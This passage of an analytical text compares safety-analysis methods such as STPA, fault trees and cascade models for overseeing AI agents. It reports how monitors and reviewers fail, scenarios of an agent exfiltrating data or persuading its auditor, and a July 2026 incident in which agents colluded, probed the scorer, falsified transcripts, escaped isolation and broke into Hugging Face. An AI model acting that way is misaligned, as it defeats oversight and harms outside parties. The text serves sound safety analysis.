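**Losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome that the system's stakeholders won't accept, such as strangers obtaining customer records. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. Here, the hazard is that the agent is sending customer records to an outside server without permission. Inverting the hazard gives a safety constraint that the agent must not send records out without permission.

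**Control structure.** The analyst draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. The company's managers set the reviewer's rules and working hours, and they receive a weekly count of open requests. The reviewer approves or blocks the agent's actions, and sees the log and the agent's own summaries.

**Unsafe control actions.** For every command in the diagram, the analyst considers four ways in which it could lead to a hazard. The reviewer's command to block an action gives these:

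| Type | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The controller doesn't give the command | The reviewer lets an unauthorised transfer go ahead |
| The controller gives it when it is harmful | The reviewer blocks a security update, so a known weakness stays open |
| The timing or order is wrong | The reviewer blocks a transfer after the records have left |
| It lasts for the wrong length of time | The reviewer lifts a block before anyone has found out what the agent was doing |

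**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analyst works out why a controller might do any of these things. The controller might receive bad feedback, or have a wrong model of the process it controls, conflicting goals or too little authority. A correct command might also have no effect.

### A hazard with nothing broken

Suppose the monitor blocks the actions it recognises as unauthorised and passes doubtful ones to the reviewer, who can read 20 requests an hour. Any request that waits more than ten minutes goes ahead automatically, because the sales department had complained about delays. At first the monitor passes on 15 requests an hour, and the reviewer keeps up. Then, as a precaution, the company makes the monitor more sensitive, and it passes on 30 requests an hour. The extra 15 are all harmless.

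The reviewer still reads 20 an hour, so about 10 out of every 30 go ahead unread. Of those the reviewer does read, 1 harmful action in 10 still gets past. If harmful requests expire as often as harmless ones, the share of harmful actions that pass this safeguard is:

1/3 + 2/3 × 1/10 = 0.4

In the original event tree, 100 unauthorised actions a year reached the reviewer, 10 got past, and the emergency stop missed 1 of those. Now 40 get past and the emergency stop misses 4. Making the monitor more cautious has quadrupled the company's risk, even though the monitor sends the reviewer what it should, the reviewer judges as well as before and the timer runs correctly. The managers don't notice because expired requests leave the queue, so the weekly count shows no backlog.

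With STPA, the analyst considers when a block might come too late, which leads to the waiting time and then to the timer. Two remedies follow from the loop. The company could stop expired requests instead of letting them go ahead, and it could show the managers how many requests expire. Once somebody has thought of the timer, a fault tree can include it too, as an event with a probability of one third.

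In a related technique, broken links, the analyst draws a network of the information that passes between people, machines and tasks, then works out what would happen if each link failed. The ergonomist Paul Salmon and colleagues have applied it to an imagined military drone run by artificial general intelligence. For the company, breaking the link between the log and the reviewer would show how much depends on the log. The managers' problem is harder to find this way, because the analyst tests only the links in the network, and none of them carries the number of expired requests to the managers.

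### An STPA of an AI company's own agent

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to an agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent can read confidential code and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. Mylius took the scenario from a published sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. He notes that leading developers say they find hazards through workshops and expert discussions, but describe no systematic method.

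He started from six losses and 18 hazards, and followed one hazard in detail: the agent sends confidential data outside the company. The control structure includes two AI monitors, a human auditor and the team that maintains the safeguards. Mylius then traced several unsafe control actions to possible causes, three of which show how varied these can be:

- The team detects an attempt to steal code but delays the shutdown, because managers want urgent research finished and the security staff lack the authority to insist.
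- A program orders the agent's memory erased and assumes that this worked. A bug prevented it, and nothing checks the result.
- The agent persuades the auditor that suspicious work is harmless.

Only the second route involves a broken part. The third requires both a channel through which the agent's arguments reach the auditor and an auditor they can persuade. Closing the channel would remove the third route even if the auditor remained easy to persuade.

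Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods may miss, though he doesn't claim that only STPA could find them. The evidence for this conclusion is modest, because the sketch he used for comparison wasn't meant to be exhaustive and no second team worked on the same scenario without STPA. His exercise shows that STPA produces plausible additions to a safety case, but not that it does better than a well-run workshop.

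### Causes of loss of control, part by part

Mylius analysed one system, whereas Barrett and colleagues wanted a list of prompts that analysts could reuse. They examined each part of the simplest possible control loop, between human controllers and a system containing an AI. They describe 16 loss scenarios in detail.

| Part of the loop | Scenarios | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The controllers' rules for acting | 5 | Safety rules are missing, unsuitable or too slow, the controllers relax them too early, or they depend on the AI too much to use them |
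| The controllers' beliefs about the AI | 6 | They misjudge its goals, its honesty, its abilities or how it behaves in new conditions |
| The system containing the AI | 4 | The AI follows only some commands, or only those that suit its own goals |
| The channels for commands and feedback | 1 | The AI treats a genuine command as coming from an impostor |

Eleven of the 16 scenarios concern the human side. In one, the controllers know they should switch the system off and are able to, but they leave it on because too much revenue or too many services depend on it. Testing the off switch would not reveal this problem. Similarly, in the rule-relaxing scenario, a period without accidents persuades people that they never needed the rules, when they may only have been lucky.

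The hazard is sometimes the controllers' command rather than the AI's disobedience. Barrett and colleagues include a case in which the AI understands the system's purpose better than its controllers do and refuses a dangerous command. Of the four types of unsafe action, they consider errors of timing and duration the hardest to prevent, because an AI can act much faster than the people who control it.

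Barrett and colleagues tried their prompts on an imagined intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to look for bomb threats in chat messages. They found the prompts easy to apply, and many fitted the case. Because they wrote the prompts themselves, this was a demonstration rather than an independent test.

Their loop covers only the period when the system is in use, not its design or training. It omits interactions among several AI agents, AI that helps or replaces the human controller, and malicious people. It includes company management and regulators only as a source of rules, although they are controllers with feedback and beliefs of their own. It also omits systems in which nobody is clearly in charge and AI systems that modify their own training. STPA can represent at least some of these arrangements, since Mylius's diagram contained several AI models, but the list of prompts doesn't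 yet cover them.

A very advanced AI system may also be impossible to control, and a diagram of its controls would then be no help in running it. Barrett and colleagues reply that drawing the diagram could help designers recognise this before they build the system. But the designers would have to know that a control wouldn't work, and they could miss this if they were wrong about the AI's abilities.

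### Tests against fault trees

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with fault trees and with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, analysts list how each part of a system could fail and trace the effects. The experiment had 21 students, divided into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system). The groups had two hours of training in each method, then up to two hours per task to produce one joint list of safety requirements for the software.

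| Average result | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all requirements found | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement found | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

The differences in the share of requirements found were statistically significant for every pair of methods. STPA took significantly longer than fault trees or FMEA, which took about the same time as each other. The students rated the three methods about equally easy to understand and to use. They rated STPA as significantly more applicable to the task than FMEA, although the paper's abstract reports no difference in applicability. The extra time seems to have been productive, since dividing the share found by the time taken gives about 23% of the requirements per hour for STPA, 21% for FMEA and 16% for fault trees.

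These results overstate STPA's advantage. The comparison of requirements rests on nine lists, three for each method. The three shares in the first row add up to 100%, which suggests that Abdulkhaleq and Wagner either found no overlap between the methods or counted shared requirements more than once. A method therefore scores higher by listing more requirements, and nobody weighed their importance. The types in the second row came partly from Leveson's classification of control flaws, which probably favours her method. Students with little experience of safety analysis may also benefit more than professionals do from a method with many prompts.

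The task also limits what the experiment shows. The students had to find requirements for software, and when software does the wrong thing, it has often followed its design exactly. They didn't have to estimate how likely an accident was, which fault trees can do and STPA can't. The experiment therefore supports using STPA to search for hazards in software, but it doesn't show which method to use for calculating likelihood afterwards.

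The industrial evidence supports the same conclusion but has its own weaknesses. Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with ARP 4761, a standard safety process for aircraft, on a wheel brake. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's summary, STPA found hazards that the standard process had omitted, particularly those involving software, people and operations. But the comparison covered only one system, and Leveson and colleagues had an interest in the result.

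Google tried STPA on the reliability of its services. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months. According to Mylius, they concluded that fixing the defects they found would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is evidence that the method can be worth the effort, though two good engineers might have found the same defects in the same time with a different method.

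### Probabilities, analysts and completeness

STPA does not assign probabilities, so, like other qualitative scenarios, it is weak at deciding which precautions to fund. Mylius suggests setting priorities by tracing each unsafe control action to the hazards and losses it could cause. This hardly helps in his own example, where three of the four actions he examined are linked to the same 12 hazards and the fourth to 10. These links can show how bad the consequences might be, but not how often a manager will overrule the security team.

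Some researchers whom Barrett and colleagues cite reply that probabilities taken from component failures don't suit complex systems that include AI. That is a good reason to distrust a precise figure, but it doesn't rule out every calculation. A sensible compromise is to search for hazards with STPA, then calculate where the data allow. For example, the company could count the expired requests and put the result into its event tree.

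The results of STPA also depend on who draws the control structure. An analyst who leaves the sales department out of the diagram may never learn why the timer exists. Mylius replies that the diagram makes such choices visible, so colleagues can check them, and that the four types of unsafe action divide the search into small, definite parts. This should reduce the differences between analysts, but the Stuttgart experiment can't confirm that it does, because no two groups applied the same method to the same system.

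Barrett and colleagues accept that STPA, like any other technique, can't guarantee a complete list of hazards. Its fixed prompts do ensure that the analyst considers every command in the diagram in four ways. A finished table can therefore give a false sense of security, because empty cells are easy to spot in it but controllers missing from the diagram don't appear at all. Kaplan and Garrick's extra category for unlisted scenarios is still necessary, and STPA offers no way to assign it a probability.

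A more practical complaint is that the method takes too long for companies racing each other. Mylius numbered at least 24 commands in his control structure. Checking each for the four types of unsafe control action means at least 96 checks before the search for causes begins. He answers that a company can start with the hazards it fears most and reuse much of the work for later systems. Google's analysis took five months of part-time work, which makes this plausible for a stable service, but an AI company that changes its tools every few weeks would have to revise the diagram just as often.

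### The July 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skill. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran with reduced safeguards, and one internal research model drove most of the activity.

OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone and without access to the open internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents instead exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

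Unsolvable test tasks played a large part in the incident. In its technical report, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the solutions, while METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. On either account, the agents were trying to pass by means that OpenAI hadn't intended.

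Several layers of protection failed together. The barriers separating the agents from the internet and from each other depended on the same internal software service, so weaknesses in that service undermined both. OpenAI's monitoring of its models' written reasoning had concentrated on other uses and didn't catch the attack. OpenAI had also deliberately left out the safeguards it applies to its commercial products, to measure what the models could do. The people who could have stopped the tests had warnings but didn't understand them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is mainly about these missed warnings.

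A fault tree and an STPA would record the same events differently.

| Date | What happened | Fault tree | STPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm. Staff trace it to the test and advise that the run need not stop | The alarm works and the response fails | Nobody gives the command to stop |
| 5–7 July | Staff discover that agents have taken over the shared service. They rebuild it, and the tests resume | The repair leaves another weakness open | The stop is too short, and the restart comes while the hazard remains |
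| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet and break into Hugging Face | Isolation and detection fail | The controllers lack the feedback they need to act |
| 19 July | A new alarm leads staff to stop the tests | Alarm and response work, after the top event | The stop comes too late |

A fault tree with "agents break into an outside company" as the top event would show that four things had to happen together: the agents went beyond their task, isolation failed, an outside system was open to attack and nobody stopped the tests in time. If the analyst drew the shared service under both barriers, the tree would also show that the barriers weren't independent. This analysis is valuable, and it supports OpenAI's conclusion that each security objective needs several independent controls.

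However, the fault tree would end at an event such as "staff don't stop the run", with a probability that nobody could have estimated well. With STPA, analysts go on to examine what the staff believed. OpenAI writes that the significance of the agents' communication was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". Its report doesn't explain the advice of 27 June. One plausible reason for it is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so staff may have thought that an alarm they could trace to the test needed no further explanation.

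Feedback had also become less reliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scoring and monitoring systems see. Both findings can be true if the two organisations examined different records, but anyone who relied on the transcripts alone would have had a partly false picture. METR's figures are uncertain because there was so much text that its researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

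On 19 July, the agents acted faster than staff responded, which made matters worse. The alarm came at 12:03, and staff began to stop the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained deeper access to OpenAI's infrastructure. Barrett and colleagues had identified this mismatch in speed as a special difficulty, but their list of prompts excludes the communication among agents that made this attack possible.

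Fitting events into STPA's categories afterwards is easy and doesn't show that an STPA would have prevented the attack. Mylius's analysis is slightly better evidence because it was published the year before. It included a scenario in which a team delays a shutdown after an agent tries to send data out, which resembles what happened. But Mylius attributed the delay to commercial pressure, while OpenAI's account describes people who failed to see how serious the situation was. The UN's scientific panel on AI also warned that safeguards couldn't keep pace with AI's capabilities, in a preliminary report released on 1 July (UN, 2026), but this warning was too broad to give anyone at OpenAI a reason to stop a particular test.

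An STPA would examine the decisions of late June and early July most closely, but these decisions also have the least independent evidence. OpenAI set the period that METR could investigate, and METR concentrated on 7 to 13 July. The review did not cover OpenAI's investigation process or its plans for repair, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text. Fortune (2026) also reported the limit on dates. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* stresses that METR's review wasn't a full search for root causes, as METR had made clear.

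OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' reasoning, and it states that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be so, but the alarm of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in and didn't stop it. OpenAI addresses this more directly by now expecting staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds. As with the remedy for the company's expired requests, uncertainty or silence now leads to a stop. This will work only if staff don't get into the habit of declaring alerts false to keep the tests running.

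## Feedback, gradual drift and cascades

If nearly all of OpenAI's alerts are false, staff may get quicker at dismissing them, and after a year the new 30-minute rule for pausing tests may stop very little. A fault tree needs one failure rate for the staff's response, but in this case the rate would change between the first month and the twelfth. Analysts use other models when failures must happen in a certain order, change the system over time or spread.

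| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Data that are hard to get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamic fault tree | Causes of one outcome, with gates for order, spares and dependence | Chance of the outcome by a given date | Failure rates of parts on standby |
| Markov model | The system's possible states and the rates of moving between them | Share of time in each state | Rates for rare moves, such as a second failure during a repair |
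| System dynamics | Quantities that build up or run down, and rules linking them | The path of each quantity over time | How strongly and how fast people react |
| Network model | Who depends on whom, and how easily failure passes between them | The size of cascades, and any threshold | Links that nobody has recorded |
| Agent-based model | Rules of behaviour for each individual | The range of outcomes over many runs | Evidence that the simulated individuals behave like real ones |

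### Order, spares and repair

Dynamic fault trees add a priority-AND gate for cases such as the smoke alarm, where the order of failures matters. *One Net Fits All* (2018) defines this gate as failing only if its inputs fail in order from left to right. Suppose a house has a fire in 1 year in 100, the alarm's battery dies in 1 year in 10, and nobody replaces it before the year ends. If these events are independent, both happen in 1 year in 1,000. If their timing is also random, the battery dies first in half of those years, so a fire with no working alarm happens in 1 year in 2,000.

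Other gates represent backups. *Formal Probabilistic Analysis of Dynamic Fault Trees in HOL4* (2018) explains that a cold spare can fail only while it is running, whereas a hot spare is as likely to fail on standby as in use. According to *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019), ordinary fault trees can't faithfully represent cold spares, which matter for vehicles that have to keep operating after a fault. The distinction also applies to people. A reviewer who takes over only in emergencies may lose skill while waiting, so an analyst who models that reviewer as a cold spare will be too optimistic.

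To calculate the result, analysts often turn the tree into a Markov model. Take the office building whose two lifts share the load. It has three states: both lifts running, one running and none running. While both run, each breaks down once in 100 weeks on average. A lift that has to carry everybody breaks down once in 20 weeks. A repair takes two weeks on average, and the mechanic can mend only one lift at a time. In the long run, moves between neighbouring states balance in both directions:

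time with one running ÷ time with both running = (2/100) ÷ (1/2) = 0.04

time with none running ÷ time with one running = (1/20) ÷ (1/2) = 0.1

The building therefore has no working lift for about 0.4% of the time, or 34 hours a year. Without the extra wear on the remaining lift, the figure would be 7 hours. Halving the repair time would reduce the 34 hours to 9, because the remaining lift would spend less time running alone and any double breakdown would end sooner.

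In a Markov model, what happens next depends only on the present state, not on how long the system has been in it. *BDDs Strike Back* (2022) notes that analysts restrict dynamic fault trees to exponentially distributed failure times for this reason. In such a model, a lift that has run for ten years is no more likely to fail next week than a new one. An analyst can represent wear or boredom by adding states such as "tired reviewer", but each extra part that can be working or broken doubles the number of states.

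### A reviewer who catches less each month

System dynamics, which Jay Forrester developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1950s, handles gradual change more directly. The analyst describes a system as stocks, such as the water in a bath, and flows that change them, such as the water from the tap. A stock can affect its own flows, so the model can contain feedback loops.

Suppose the managers of the company with the AI agent judge the danger by how many unauthorised actions the reviewer catches. After each quiet month they give the reviewer a little less time, and the share of actions the reviewer catches falls by 5% of its current value. After a year:

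90% × 0.95¹² ≈ 49%

The agent behaves as before, the monitor and the emergency stop still fail 1 time in 10, and 100 unauthorised actions a year still reach the reviewer.

| Month | Reviewer's catch rate | Actions caught per month | Actions passing all safeguards, as a yearly rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 77% | 6.4 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 66% | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 57% | 4.7 | 4.3 |
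| 12 | 49% | 4.1 | 5.1 |

No part has failed, but the company's risk is five times as high as before. The managers see only that the number of actions the reviewer catches has almost halved, and they take this as a reason for further cuts. They may not discover their mistake quickly, since there is a 36% chance that no harmful action gets through in the first six months.

An event tree would give the right risk for any month if someone entered that month's catch rate. But it can't predict the decline, because it doesn't include the managers' rule. The managers could intervene by changing that rule, setting the reviewer's hours by the share of planted test actions the reviewer catches. A falling catch rate would then lead to more review instead of less.

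The 5% is invented, and there is little evidence for the real rate, though researchers agree that catch rates fall over time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how people move from approving each action to watching a stream of actions to reading a summary afterwards. It cites work by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that experts as well as novices become complacent about reliable automation, and that training doesn't easily prevent this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says that "oversight degrades the overseer." *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that overload can begin long before any particular failure gets through. This work doesn't establish whether a catch rate falls by 5% a month or 5% a decade, and the model's forecast depends almost entirely on that number.

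Some feedback loops run away once they pass a certain point. Jenny Rudolph and Nelson Repenning, in *Disaster Dynamics* (2002), modelled an organisation handling a steady stream of ordinary interruptions. The pressure of a small backlog makes people work faster, but a large backlog overwhelms them, so they clear fewer interruptions than arrive and the backlog grows. A short burst of extra work can push the organisation past this point, and the backlog then keeps growing after the burst ends. Because none of the interruptions needs to be unusual, an analyst who looked only for rare, dramatic causes would miss this route to disaster.

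### Drift towards danger

The engineer Jens Rasmussen (not the Norman Rasmussen who led the Reactor Safety Study) described a more general form of decline in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). Managers push for lower costs, and staff look for ways to make their work easier. These pressures move an organisation away from bankruptcy and exhaustion, but often towards the limit of safe operation. People can usually feel the pressures but can't tell where that limit is.

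Extra safeguards can hide the limit of safe operation. When one person skips a check, nothing happens, because other safeguards still work. Whether the shortcut is dangerous depends on which checks other people are skipping, and they may be in another department. Rasmussen used the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, to show how separate decisions about design, schedules and cargo can combine to cause an accident. He concluded that campaigns for greater care only counteract pressures that never stop, and he preferred to make the limit visible and let people practise working near it.

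In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined how people come to accept a danger they have seen. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the space shuttle's boosters as early as the second flight, in 1981. The engineers, who hadn't expected this, investigated, judged that the damage was within a safe margin and continued. The next case of damage then looked normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that people followed the procedures while what counted as "acceptable" shifted, and she rejected the common account that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule.

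The space shuttle programme had completed 24 successful flights before *Challenger* broke up in January 1986. That record was weak evidence of safety, because even if each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, 24 successes in a row would happen 38% of the time.

Rasmussen's pressures and Vaughan's shifting standards can both explain why the company's managers would keep cutting review. But investigators usually look for drift after an accident, when any past compromise looks like a step towards the accident. Many organisations take shortcuts for years without a disaster, and few people write books about them. Both accounts are therefore much better at explaining how drift happens than at predicting where it will end.

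### When each failure sets off others

A cascade is a spread of failures in which each failure can set off further ones. Suppose each failure sets off R others on average. The first failure leads to R more, those lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

| R | Expected failures from one initial failure |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
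| 0.99 | 100 |

If R is above 1, a cascade can grow until nothing is left to fail. When R is close to 1, a small error in R greatly changes the expected number of failures. If an analyst knows only that R lies between 0.85 and 0.95, the expected number could be anywhere from 7 to 20.

Cascades also vary widely in size. At R = 0.9, if the number of further failures that each failure directly triggers follows a Poisson distribution (the usual formula for random counts), 41% of initial failures trigger no others. A few very large cascades account for much of the average of 10, and a company could easily operate for years without having one.

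Halving the number of initial failures halves the total, and so does reducing R from 0.9 to 0.8. If R is 0.99, reducing it to 0.98 is enough to halve the total. When failures spread easily, interrupting the spread can therefore take much less effort than preventing every initial failure.

In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to AI agents. In the simplest version of their model, R is the number of other agents a misbehaving agent passes its work to before somebody corrects or isolates it, multiplied by the chance that each recipient continues the misbehaviour. They tested four language models on 20 tasks. When given ordinary work, each model took a prohibited action on at most one task. When given another agent's unfinished work that was already heading towards a prohibited action, the models took that action on 8 to 19 tasks.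 They did so less often when given the same harmful request directly.

If these figures were the chance that an agent continues the misbehaviour, R would stay below 1 only if each misbehaving agent passed its work to fewer than about 2.5 others in the best case, or barely more than one in the worst. But Wu and colleagues didn't measure how often agents pass work on in real systems or how soon someone stops them. Their experiment covers a single step, with unsafe work they had made themselves, so it doesn't demonstrate a cascade. They also found that two supposedly separate test environments in a public tool could exchange data over a default network. Switching the network off for the receiving environment blocked this, which illustrates how reducing contact can lower R without making any agent behave better.

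### Two networks that depend on each other

Real failures spread along particular connections, but the formula for R treats them all alike. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them, which run on the stations' electricity. Each node in one network depends on one node in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. When some nodes fail, their partners fail too, which cuts off more nodes, and the failures pass back and forth between the networks until no more nodes fail.

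For large random networks they could calculate where collapse begins. Suppose each node has four connections on average.

| | One network alone | Two interdependent networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of nodes that must fail at random before the network falls apart | 75% | 39% |
| Share of all nodes still working just before that point | Close to zero | About 31% |

A single network shrinks gradually as nodes fail, but two interdependent networks can go from having almost a third of their nodes working to practically none after a few more failures. A single random network needs an average of more than one connection per node to hold together, while the interdependent pair needs about 2.45.

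A few very well-connected hubs make a single network more robust against random failures but, unexpectedly, can make a pair of interdependent networks more fragile, because a hub in one may depend on a poorly connected node in the other. Strengthening each network separately could therefore make the pair more fragile.

Simulations agreed with the calculations, which confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that power grids behave this way. Real grids aren't random networks, and many stations can run for a while without outside computers. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a companion paper with the same title, also covers networks that depend on each other only partly. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin showed in the same year that the collapse becomes gradual instead of sudden when the dependence is weak enough. Backup power for some of the computers reduces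 the dependence, so besides keeping those computers running, it may make a wider collapse more gradual.

### Errors, opinions and growth among AI agents

AI agents can pass on mistakes without anything breaking. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an agent typically accepts another agent's faulty output and builds on it, where a person might have questioned it. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), Xie, Zhu and colleagues measured this in six popular software frameworks for teams of agents by giving the first agent an outdated notice about where to find some data. In five of the six frameworks, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in some teams with a reviewer.

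In two frameworks where a central agent coordinates the rest, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent, while one that began with an ordinary worker reached 10% of the agents in one framework and 16% in the other. The coordinator's messages are therefore a natural place to check for errors.

These results probably overstate the danger of everyday mistakes, because the notice was part of the first agent's standing instructions, which carry unusual authority. When Xie and colleagues put a plain false claim into ordinary messages, in most cases it reached the final product in fewer than 12% of runs, though in one case the figure was 47%.

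Their network model predicts that an error will spread from a small start if:

β × ρ > δ

Here β is the chance that an agent picks up the error from a neighbour in one round, δ is the chance that it drops the error, and ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. Suppose β is 0.05 and δ is 0.3. In a team of four in which everyone reads everyone's messages, ρ is 3, so βρ is 0.15, which is less than δ, and the error dies out. In a team of ten such agents connected the same way, ρ is 9, so βρ is 0.45 and the error spreads. However, in a strict one-way chain, ρ is zero, so the criterion predicts no growth, even though an error can still travel from the first agent to the last.

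**Conformity.** Groups of agents can also become stuck in a position that none of them would choose alone. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, had 50 copies of a language model choose repeatedly between two opinions, each time seeing what all the others had chosen. They found that the chance of choosing the first opinion closely follows:

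P = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

In this formula, m runs from −1 (everyone else holds the second opinion) to 1 (everyone else holds the first), β now measures conformity, h measures the model's own preference, and tanh is a standard S-shaped function. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. If everyone else holds the second, it chooses the first only 3% of the time. A group that starts with the wrong opinion can therefore keep it.

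De Marzo and colleagues then added agents that never change their minds, and later removed them. On one question about gender, 35 such agents changed the opinion of a group of 50, and the change lasted after they were removed. On a question about renewable energy versus fossil fuels, even 225 had no lasting effect, because the model's own preference was too strong. "Misalignment" here means holding an opinion that the group wouldn't reach from a balanced start, which need not be harmful. The agents also had no memory and no task, so the result may not apply to agents that can check facts.

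**Growth.** Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, consider agents that break into computers to run more agents. With N agents, the population changes over one attempt by about:

N × (κ × p(N) − μ)

Here p(N) is the chance that a joint attempt succeeds, κ is the number of agents added per existing agent after a success, and μ is the fraction of agents lost in the meantime. Suppose κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1. The group then grows only if its success rate is above 20%. If 10 agents succeed 10% of the time, the group shrinks. If 100 agents working together succeed 30% of the time, it grows by about 5 agents per attempt, even though no single agent has become more capable.

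Tests on small groups could therefore miss the danger, so Crawley and Tanaka recommend increasing group size gradually in controlled conditions. They present their theory as a toy theory, not a source of precise predictions. It assumes that large groups are no easier to detect than small ones. If defenders notice large groups sooner, μ rises with N, and the threshold could move up or disappear.

**Simulated societies.** Agent-based models simulate each individual instead of using a single equation. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) placed ten AI agents in a simulated town for 15 days, and repeated the simulation with different language models but the same rules and starting conditions.

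| Model running the agents | Survivors out of 10 | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | Stable self-government, no crimes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Crimes accumulated throughout |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | Crimes rose quickly, then levelled off |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few crimes, but no coordination |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence and arson, with everyone dead within four days |

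Agents in the mixed town also behaved differently from agents running the same model in a single-model town, so testing a model alone may not predict how it behaves alongside other models. The researchers, who work for the firm that built the platform, report figures from one run per town but say that repeated runs gave the same broad pattern. The study shows that group outcomes can vary widely, but a simulated town is too unlike a workplace for a company to use the results to decide which model to buy.

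### Normal accidents and their critics

A network model requires a list of connections. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that for some systems nobody can draw up such a list. He looked at interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that people neither planned nor can readily see. It is tightly coupled if one event follows another so fast, or so inevitably, that there is no slack for recovery. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a university is complex but loosely coupled. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow expected serious accidents there whatever the staff did. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, not because they are frequent.

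Three Mile Island was his leading example. Before the pumps stopped, workers had been clearing a blocked water purifier, and water had probably leaked into an air line that controlled valves elsewhere in the plant. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves shut after maintenance, and a repair tag hung over one of the indicator lights. The relief valve had stuck open, but its control-room light went out when the valve received the signal to close. The operators had learnt never to let the vessel that regulates pressure fill with water, so when its gauge rose, they cut back the emergency cooling. Each step made some sense to them, but during the accident they couldn't work out how the steps fitted together.

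Perrow also warned that redundancy can add new failures. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate added as a late safety measure came loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused some of the fuel to melt. For the company with the AI agent, a fourth independent safeguard would prevent 0.9 harmful actions a year. If the safeguard needs wide access to the company's systems, and its own faults cause more than 0.9 equally harmful events a year, the company is better off without it.

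**High-reliability organisations.** In the 1980s, a group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts began to study organisations that run hazardous systems with very few disasters, among them US aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Perrow had argued that complexity requires people on the spot to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control, and that no organisation can do both. The Berkeley group found that carriers switch between the two. In routine periods the crew follows rank, but when the pace rises, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions, and even junior sailors can halt a landing. Crews also train constantly and report their own mistakes.

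These cases show that good organisation can achieve more than Perrow allowed. They don't show that it always works, because the researchers chose organisations with good records and didn't compare them with similar ones that had failed. Carrier crews also repeat the same operation thousands of times and see at once when it goes wrong, while a reviewer who never finds out which actions they missed has neither advantage.

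Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons, and found more support for Perrow. In 1968, for example, a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near the Thule radar base in Greenland. It was monitoring the base so that commanders wouldn't mistake a broken communication link for a Soviet attack. If it had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, they might have wrongly concluded that the Soviets had attacked. However, no accidental nuclear war happened, and near misses can count as evidence for either theory.

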